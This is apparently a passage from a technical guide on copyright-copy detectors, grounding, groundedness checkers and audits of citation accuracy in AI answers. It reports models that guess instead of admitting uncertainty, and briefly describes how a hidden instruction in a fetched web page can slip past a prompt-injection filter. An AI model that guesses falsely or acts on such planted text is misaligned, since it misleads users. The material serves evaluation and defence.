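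The limit of 200 characters is around 33 words, which is close to the research standard. The limit for lyrics is much shorter, so a reply can exceed it and still be too short for the detector to check. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the detector accepts English text of between 110 and 10,000 characters by default. A reply containing only twelve words of a song would exceed the lyrics limit at about 60 characters.

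The text detector is meant to catch more than exact copies, since Microsoft also counts long passages that are "substantially similar" to a news article. Microsoft doesn't give figures for how often it succeeds. The code detector can't find code that developers added to GitHub after its index ends. When it finds a match, it returns the licence and the addresses of the repositories, according to Microsoft's guide for developers. A customer who turns either detector off may lose Microsoft's legal protection, because the *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes the detectors a condition of that protection for some uses.

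GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes Copilot's original filter, which blocked suggestions with 150 or more characters of matching public code, ignoring differences in spacing. Developers can now choose to see matching suggestions, along with the repositories that contain the code and any licences. GitHub refreshes its index of public code every few months, so the newest code may be missing. The index also leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub.

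Matches typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions. The check misses short or altered copies and copies of code outside the index, so this figure doesn't measure how many suggestions contain copied code. When Copilot suggests code as a developer types, it gives the source of a match only after the developer accepts the suggestion unchanged. If the developer renames a variable first, GitHub no longer checks the code for a match, although the original code's licence may still apply.

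### Near-copies that pass an exact check

Ippolito and colleagues tested how much copying a filter would miss even if it caught every exact match. They ran their Bloom filter while the model was generating text. If the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from the index, the software blocked it and the model had to use another, so the model could not output an indexed sequence exactly.

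Researchers tested a filter that blocks tokens during generation on four versions of GPT-Neo, an open model, using 50-token prompts from its training data. The continuations became much less similar to the originals, but some were still close copies. When the filter blocked a token, the model often chose a slight variation, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different space, then continued the memorised passage. This happened with ordinary prompts that contained no instruction to disguise the copying.

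In another test, without the filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones up to doubled the measured amount of memorised text. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of closeness is imprecise and may include passages that a person wouldn't consider copied. In SAIF's entry on sensitive data disclosure, Google cites a study of this kind and warns that checkers for verbatim repetition "may be insufficient". The same weakness affects privacy, since a customer's address with one comma missing still reveals where they live.

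More recent measurements support this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The researchers could extract 1.42% of the passages exactly, and 2.57% when they allowed up to five token changes in a 50-token passage. Both figures are minimums, because the search can miss some copies.

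The gap was more striking for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, where 1,606 passages counted as extractable only after the researchers included near-copies. For 1,289 of those, the model could not produce the exact text under the test's settings, so an exact check would have missed every copy. The differences were often tiny, such as an extra space after a dash.

Developers can fix part of this problem by removing spaces, punctuation and capital letters before comparing texts, but that wouldn't help with "farmhouse kitchen". To catch changed words, a detector has to measure similarity, and its developer has to choose a threshold, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as in a safety filter. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which already handles reordered and paraphrased text. They also point out that the right standard depends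 on the material, because programmers and novelists have different ideas of what counts as copying.

### What a detector can't settle

A match doesn't prove infringement. When Microsoft released its text detector, Shao (2024) wrote in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* that a result of "true" means the detector has identified the content as a "Copyright Violation". That goes too far, because the detector only compares wording. The copyright may have expired, the retailer may have a licence, or the law may allow the quotation, for example in a review. Two people can also write the same thing independently. The US Supreme Court has used the example of two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other, and considered both poems original.

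The absence of a match doesn't make a text lawful, either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that infringement doesn't require identical duplication. US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and they apply different tests. If the model rewrote a rival's whole catalogue in the style of the "farmhouse kitchen" sentence, the result could infringe without a single match. An output check also can't resolve whether the model itself contains an unlawful copy. A German and an English court have reached opposite conclusions on that question, though about different models.

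The page that a detector names may not be the original. Google prefers a popular source, which is convenient for readers, but the most popular page may be a copy. In a sample log from GitHub, one snippet matches two repositories, one with a GPL licence and one for which GitHub found no licence. The snippet solves FizzBuzz, a standard exercise for beginners, so probably neither author invented it. A developer who follows the licence on the named page could be following the wrong one, since someone may have copied the code there without permission.

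Cooper and colleagues found the same problem with Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced passages from four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A detector with only Coates's book in its index would have identified the wrong source.

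### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed a different kind of protection, a mathematical limit on how likely a model is to copy. They compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. Any similarity between the safe model's output and that work is a coincidence.

Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the real model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *s*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the safe model. The real model is *k*-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, every prompt and every response that it could give:

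log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *s*(*y* | *x*)] ≤ *k*

This is the stricter of two versions, and the other limits the average over responses. The strict version leads directly to a bound on copying:

probability of a copy ≤ 2ᵏ × probability that the safe model produces one

Suppose the safe model would write something very close to the rival's armchair description once in a billion responses, and *k* is 10. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the real model would do so at most about once in a million.

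One way to guarantee that a model is unlikely to copy is to divide the training data into two parts, with each copyrighted work in only one of them. Developers train a model on each part, then combine the two models so that text favoured by only one becomes unlikely. This works only if they find every copy of a work, which is hard for passages that people quote all over the web. A retailer can't add the guarantee to another company's model, because the guarantee depends on how that company trained the model.

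The guarantee concerns only the model's output, so a model whose weights contained its entire training set could still qualify if it never reproduced the text. Someone also has to decide how large *k* can be, and the right value may differ between a poem and a picture. If the prompt contains a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will repeat it with high probability, so the limit allows the real model to repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

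Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against copying from a single prompt unrelated to the training data, but it does not guarantee protection over a series of prompts. In the armchair example, a user might collect the description in three pieces, one per response. Their combined allowance is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so even if the safe model had only a one-in-a-billion chance of producing all three pieces, the bound would no longer rule anything out.

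The definition also provides no guarantee for a single prompt built from a work's ideas, such as the plot of a novel. This is a serious gap because copyright protects how an author expresses ideas, not the ideas themselves, so a user could write such a prompt without copying anything and still receive the author's words.

Cohen's alternative is based on how the user would behave in a "clean room", with a model trained without the copyrighted work. If the user would be unlikely to copy the work there, the guarantee keeps the risk of copying low with the real model too. It does not protect a user who sets out to reproduce the work.

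Developers could meet this standard with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one item of training data can affect the model. But Cohen's proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from each copyrighted work, so developers would again have to find all the copies. Ippolito and colleagues reported in 2022 that differential privacy made generative models worse, and that no state-of-the-art large language model used it.

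## How does grounding tie an answer to sources?

Grounding gives a model passages to answer from and links statements in the answer to the passages that support them. A groundedness check is a separate step that compares the finished answer with those passages and can block it. Unlike a copying detector, it compares meaning, so an answer can pass without sharing any phrases with its source.

### Why a model without sources may guess

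Without sources, the retailer's support assistant has only the patterns in its weights. If the retailer changed its returns period last week, the new period can't be in the training data. The model may still complete "You can return it within" with "30", "60" or "90", since all are plausible. It could also answer "I don't know", but it won't necessarily do so.

Many tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

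Artificial Analysis' own test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, penalises wrong answers in this way. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. The table combines the test's results with figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

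| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort than at medium, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce guessing. Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was 59%. Some of that rise may come from a change to the test, because in October the company removed questions that had become too easy.

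GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, or 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. So even this model seems to have guessed at more than half of what it didn't know. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, but it probably knows far fewer of the answers.

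### From question to cited answer

Suppose a customer asks whether their chair will still come on Friday, a public holiday, and the answer is on the courier's website. According to Google, Grounding with Google Search, a tool that developers can switch on for Gemini, finds the answer in several steps.

The model first decides whether a search could improve the answer and, if so, writes one or more queries. The customer's own words would make a poor query, so the model might use the earlier conversation and today's date to write "courier Good Friday delivery" instead.

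Google Search then retrieves relevant pages. If the retailer wants answers from its own documents instead, its software usually splits those documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the query the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A question about "sending back" a chair can therefore match a passage about "returns".

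The retrieved text goes into the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Developers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the last step, the software links parts of the answer to their sources. Suppose the answer is "The courier delivers on Good Friday. It charges £5 extra." Under the format in Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, the application might receive this data with it, shortened here:

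```json
{
  "webSearchQueries": ["courier Good Friday delivery"],
  "groundingChunks": [
    {"web": {"title": "Holiday deliveries"}},
    {"web": {"title": "Surcharges"}}
  ],
  "groundingSupports": [
    {"segment": {"startIndex": 0, "endIndex": 36},
     "groundingChunkIndices": [0]},
    {"segment": {"startIndex": 37, "endIndex": 58},
     "groundingChunkIndices": [1]}
  ]
}
```

The "chunks" are the sources, numbered from 0. Each "support" links a segment of the answer to one or more of them. Here, the first sentence is linked to the holiday page and the second to the page on surcharges. The application can use the positions to place a link after each sentence.

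The positions are measured in bytes, not characters. A pound sign takes up two bytes, so the second sentence ends at byte 58 but character 57. An application that counts characters would place each link one character too late for every pound sign before it. Google's newer Interactions API instead attaches citations directly to the text, each with a start position, an end position and a page URL.

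An entry for a web page contains its address, title and domain, but not the passage that supports the claim. Entries for the retailer's own documents can include the text. To check a web citation, the retailer's software therefore has to fetch the page and find the passage.

For Gemini 3 and later models, Google charges $14 per 1,000 search queries after the first 5,000 each month. One question can lead to several queries. If the assistant grounded 100,000 answers in a month, with an average of 1.5 queries each, the retailer would pay about $2,030. It would also have to display Google's suggested searches with the answers.

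### Grounding doesn't test the answer

None of these steps checks whether the finished answer agrees with its sources. The model might read "£5" correctly and then add an unsupported claim that the courier will phone ahead. Grounding, like a system instruction, makes a good answer more likely but doesn't stop a bad one.

Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* warns that a response can arrive without any source data, for instance because the sources weren't relevant enough. The retailer's application could check the metadata and hold back such answers, but this check wouldn't show whether the links that are present support the text.

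Older Gemini models gave a confidence score to each link between a sentence and a source. In a sample answer about the weekend's weather in Chicago, the link for the sentence on temperatures scored 0.87, while the two links for a slight chance of rain scored 0.63 and 0.65. A developer could hide sentences with low scores. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty, so a developer who wants to block unsupported answers needs a separate groundedness checker.

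### Claims, entailment and the support score

A groundedness checker typically splits an answer into claims and tests whether the sources entail each one. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. "Customers can return furniture within 30 days" entails "You can return a sofa after two weeks" but not "You can return a sofa after two months". The checker then combines the results into a score.

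Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that checks an answer against sources in less than half a second. The developer sends the answer with up to 200 passages, which Google Cloud calls "facts". The service treats each sentence as one claim and requires the facts to support all of it. In Google Cloud's example, a sentence names Google's founders correctly but says the company was founded in 1975, so the whole sentence is ungrounded. The service skips sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found".

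The result is a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of claims that the facts support. One sample answer correctly states that James Cameron directed *Titanic* but wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast. Half of its claims are supported, and it scores 0.54.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has these three passages:

- A: Customers can return furniture within 30 days of delivery.
- B: We charge £25 to collect furniture.
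- C: We refund the original payment card within five working days of receiving the item.

A customer asks how to return an armchair, and the assistant replies with four claims:

| Claim | Citation given | Do the passages support it? | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return the armchair within 90 days of delivery. | A | No | No |
| Collection costs £25. | B | Yes | Yes |
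| We will refund the card you paid with. | C | Yes | Yes |
| The refund will arrive within five working days of our receiving the armchair. | None | Yes, in C | No citation |

The passages support three of the four claims, so a simple support score is 3/4 = 0.75.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Two of the three citations do, so precision is 67%. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Only the second and third of the four claims have one, so recall is 50%. The last claim is correct, but it lowers recall because it has no citation, which leaves a customer no link to check it with.

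If the application blocks answers that score below a threshold, a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 would let this one through, while any threshold above 0.75 would block it. But the 90-day claim is the most expensive mistake in the answer, and the three correct claims partly hide it. With nine correct claims and the same mistake, the score would be 0.9. Google Cloud can also return a score for each claim, so the retailer could block the answer if any single claim scored too low.

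Punctuation can also change the score when each sentence counts as one claim. If the model joined its three correct claims into one sentence, the answer would contain one supported and one unsupported sentence and score 0.5. If it put all four in one sentence, the score would be 0. The customer would receive the same information each time, but a threshold of 0.7 would let only the original version through.

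Google Cloud's "citation threshold", which is 0.6 by default, sets how confident the service must be before it cites a fact for a claim. The service doesn't block anything itself, so the retailer's application has to act on the scores.

A high support score doesn't guarantee correct citations either. In another of Google Cloud's samples, the answer correctly says that *Titanic* was released in 1997 and scores 0.99. But it cites a passage about the ship's voyage instead of the other passage, which gives the release date. This may be an error in the documentation, but a customer who followed such a citation wouldn't find the fact.

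### Microsoft's detector and its corrections

Microsoft said in 2024 that it had trained a language model specifically to judge whether a source entails a claim, refutes it or does neither. Earlier applications had asked a general model whether an answer was grounded, which Microsoft said missed too many unsupported claims. The 90-day claim contradicts passage A. A claim that the armchair comes in green would be neutral, because no passage mentions colour. Both are ungrounded, but the retailer could correct the first from its policy and would need another source to check the second.

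According to Microsoft, the detector returns a yes-or-no result, the ungrounded share of the text from 0 to 1, and the ungrounded passages. The yes-or-no result suits the returns answer better than an average, because a single false claim should trigger it. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode for live applications and a slower one that explains each finding. Developers can also choose a medical or a general setting. Microsoft has optimised the detector only for English.

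An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. It could change "90 days" to "30 days" and keep the rest of the answer, which makes it a form of sanitisation. But a correction can lose information. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The feature changes the answer from 5% to 4.5% but leaves out the date, so the customer can't tell that the rate may be old.

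### Amazon's contextual grounding check

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores each answer separately for grounding and relevance. If a customer asks about the returns period and the assistant replies that collection costs £25, the answer is grounded but irrelevant. The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and can either have Amazon's software block answers that score below either threshold or receive the result without blocking.

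The check has two versions. The older one, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. Standard allows for both, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational use. Classic is still the default, so if a developer updates a guardrail without specifying the version, it reverts to Classic and may start blocking conversational answers that previously passed.

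When an application streams its answers, the relevance check may flag an irrelevant answer only after the customer has read it. The software checks an answer in chunks and considers the whole answer relevant if any chunk is, so it can't judge an answer irrelevant until it has checked the last chunk.

Developers also have to label the source text. Amazon's other filters, including the one for prompt injection, skip text labelled only as a grounding source. If the retailer labelled a fetched web page this way, those filters wouldn't check it for the hidden instruction about the fake refund site. The grounding check might not help either, because an answer that repeats the fake link would agree with its source. Adding a second label, `guard_content`, makes the other filters check the page too.

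### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare answers with formal rules instead of passages. The retailer first turns its policy into variables and rules. It might define `daysSinceDelivery` as a whole number and `returnAllowed` as true or false, with this rule:

returnAllowed = true if and only if daysSinceDelivery ≤ 30

When the assistant answers, language models translate the conversation into values for the variables, and logic software compares them with the rule. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she can return an armchair. The result depends on what she has said about the delivery:

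- `VALID`: it came 12 days ago, so the rule proves the answer.
- `INVALID`: it came 45 days ago, so the rule disproves the answer.
- `SATISFIABLE`: she hasn't given a date, so the answer could be true or false.
- `IMPOSSIBLE`: she has said both 12 and 45 days, which contradict each other.

AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists these results among others. Based on the finding it receives, the application can withhold the answer or ask the customer for the delivery date.

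The comparison is exact, unlike an entailment model's estimate. The translation is not exact because it relies on several language models, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the descriptions of the variables the most important factor in translating correctly. If the retailer described its first variable only as "number of days", a model might count from the order instead of the delivery, and the logic software would then apply the rule correctly to the wrong number.

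A `VALID` result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may accept this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, the retailer's rule can't detect a false delivery date from a customer, so the application should take the date from the order records. The checks don't work with streaming, because they need complete responses, and they support only US English.

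### How accurate are the checkers?

Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS give no error rates in their guides to their groundedness checkers. According to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024), Amazon claimed at launch that its contextual grounding check could detect and filter more than 75% of hallucinations. Even if that is right, almost a quarter could still get through. The figure also means little without a false positive rate, because a checker that blocked every answer would catch every hallucination.

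AWS advertises accuracy of "up to 99%" for Automated Reasoning checks, but that is the best case, and a retailer with a vaguely worded policy shouldn't expect it. Developers can set how confident the translation must be and write test questions with expected results, which would give the retailer a more useful accuracy figure for its own rules.

Benchmarks for groundedness checkers generally contain claims, source passages, and labels showing which claims the passages support. Plain accuracy can be misleading on these benchmarks. If the passages support 90% of the claims, a checker that accepts every claim is 90% accurate but catches none of the unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The same checker would score (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

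A retailer can run such a test on its own answers, but a small test gives only a rough result. If the checker caught 45 of 60 ungrounded answers, the measured detection rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 63% and 84%. The test should also include the kinds of claim that are hardest to check.

Some claims are supported only by several passages together. One page might say that armchairs count as large furniture, and another that customers can return large furniture within 14 days. Together they entail that a customer can return an armchair within 14 days, but neither does alone. A checker that compares a claim with one passage at a time would wrongly reject this one. Amazon's check evaluates all the sources together, which should help avoid this error.

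Splitting documents can cause the opposite error. Google Cloud recommends breaking long documents into smaller facts, but this could separate "Customers can return furniture within 30 days" from the next sentence, "This does not apply to made-to-order pieces". If the search retrieves only the first sentence, the checker will probably accept the false claim that a customer can return a made-to-order armchair. The retailer should keep each rule in the same passage as its exceptions.

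Arithmetic is also difficult to check, because the result may not appear in any source. If an armchair arrived on 3 May, a 30-day returns period ends on 2 June, but no passage contains that date. A checker that looks for the statement in the source may reject the correct date, while one that allows inferences may accept a wrong one, such as 4 June. The application can avoid the problem by calculating the date in ordinary code and inserting it into the answer.

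A passage may also depend on context that it doesn't state. "The returns period is 30 days" could come from a page for business customers, which the checker can't detect if the heading is missing. Google Cloud lets developers attach details such as a title or author to each fact, and the service takes them into account. If the retailer added the title "Returns policy for business customers", the checker could then reject the claim for a private buyer.

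## Does grounding make answers true and citations reliable?

Grounding usually makes answers more accurate, but an answer can match its source and still be false, and a linked page doesn't always support the claim beside it. In one comparison on difficult questions, web search cut the share of a leading model's claims that lacked proper support from 60% to 30%. People also tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, even irrelevant ones.

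### Four separate properties

Suppose the retailer's returns period is 30 days. The assistant should give customers that figure and link to the returns page. A reliable cited answer needs four properties, and each can fail while the others hold:

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The source is right | The returns page still gives last year's period of 60 days, and the assistant repeats it. |
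| The answer matches the source | The page gives 30 days, but the assistant writes 90. |
| The citation points to the supporting passage | The assistant correctly writes 30 days, but links to the page on delivery charges. |
| The model relied on that passage | The model would have written 30 days without the page, and added the link because the page happened to agree. |

A groundedness checker can't reveal that the source itself is wrong or show whether the model used it.

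The outdated page is the most awkward case for the retailer because nothing else is wrong with the answer. The assistant writes "60 days" and cites a page that gives the same figure, so a groundedness checker would give the answer a perfect score. Even a careful customer who opens the link will find the wrong figure.

Lawyers face a harder version of this problem because old judgments stay in legal databases after the law changes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis research tool, a question about abortion law. The tool applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. But it linked to a different case, which was real and still valid, and only described *Casey*. A lawyer who checked only whether the linked case was still valid would have missed the mistake.

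Magesh and colleagues therefore call an answer grounded only if it cites the law that governs the question. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it matches the documents supplied, and vendors' groundedness scores measure only this. The retailer has to deal with outdated sources separately, by deleting old policies or storing the date each policy took effect so that the search can exclude outdated ones.

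### Audits of products that cite sources

In early 2023, citations in AI search products were unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had people compare the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people found more helpful often had less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

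Medical answers had similar problems. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 1,200 questions. Their automated system, SourceCheckup, split the answers into statements and compared them with the cited sources, in more than 40,000 pairs. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper on health misinformation, SourceCheckup showed that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even for models that retrieved their sources.

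The legal study by Magesh and colleagues tested specialist products that their makers had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Legal experts scored every answer by hand, and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their main claims, as incomplete.

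| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI had as few hallucinations as Lexis+ AI, but largely because it gave so few complete answers. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Several times, it stated the opposite of what a court had decided. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. These results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool.

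News poses a different difficulty because many sites republish the same article. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, CJR). It gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

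Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the Tow Center ran each query only once, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The task was still reasonable, because the researchers chose excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested more typical questions about the news. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%.

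The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for missing context or for presenting opinion as fact, so it is not the share of false answers. Gemini raised the overall figure for sourcing issues. EBU and BBC report that 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant contributed the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

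### The same model with and without sources

Error rates for grounded products don't show whether grounding helped, because the same models might have done worse without it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* by running two models with web search on and off. They chose obscure topics in law, research, medicine and coding, and followed each opening question with two more. They prompted the models to cite a source for every factual claim.

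In the first three subjects, an automated judge looked up the cited sources, including full papers where possible. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. For coding, it counted any response that used a non-existent package or function. The table gives the hallucination rates:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
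|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal with research and medical questions, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on coding.

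Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making the models report real ones correctly. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share of its claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model may therefore have a paper's summary but have to generate the details without the full text.

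The benefit is probably smaller in everyday use than in this test, because the model without search had to cite obscure sources from memory. A customer's question about returns is much easier than one about a rarely cited paper. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between two people. Still, these errors seem too small to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

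The legal study provides weaker evidence in the same direction. All three research tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without sources, and Westlaw's tool appears to have been built on GPT-4. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only the questions each tool answered directly, the answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Part of the apparent benefit came from the tools declining to answer, which is often right when the documents don't contain the answer.

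Grounding also can't help if the model doesn't search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test in which Wired magazine asked several AI products about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen". A developer whose users ask about recent events should make the application search every time, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

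### Do newer models do better?

Newer models are more often right, but their citations haven't always improved. One example is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to analyse 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

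Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Perhaps Gemini 3 could answer more of the questions from its training and relied less on the pages it linked to, but Oumi's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

Google said the study had "serious holes" and criticised its questions, which came from SimpleQA, a public benchmark. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong, so some of the 9% of errors may not be Google's. But that wouldn't explain why the links became less reliable, since whether a link supports Google's answer depends on the linked page, not on the benchmark's answer.

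The BBC's results for news improved over a shorter period. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its earlier research to 37% in its part of the EBU study.

Tests of chatbots' accuracy on news in 2026 gave very different results depending on the question format. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day news. Many of the chatbots scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions, although they did worse in Hindi and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The results probably differ partly because a multiple-choice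 question has one answer to get right, while a few paragraphs about an election can contain dozens of claims.

Developers have since replaced the models that *HalluHard* and the Oumi analysis tested. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 may well cite more accurately, but a retailer shouldn't assume they do. Google's upgrade to Gemini 3 improved the answers but made the links worse, so a retailer that changes models should test answers and links separately.

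### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. This gives it more chances to find good sources, but also more chances to lose the link between a fact and its source.

Published accuracy figures vary widely. Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the audited systems, and that many statements had no support in the report's listed sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other benchmarks. On one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, which uses tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring methods, so the figures don't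 establish a trend.

Some citations go wrong after an agent has found the right source. In many systems, several "researcher" models take notes and an "orchestrator" model combines them into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through these steps. In one case, a note correctly cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, but the orchestrator paraphrased the note and dropped the citation. In another, a note about central banks' investments cited one World Bank document, but the final report cited a different one for the same information. The detailed analysis covered only 20 questions, so it is better evidence of how these errors happen than of how often they happen.

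A developer could prevent both errors by storing each claim with its source and passage, and requiring that the whole record be kept in the final report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for linking every key claim to specific evidence in this way. A log of the agent's searches isn't enough, because it shows which pages the agent opened but not which page supports each sentence.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

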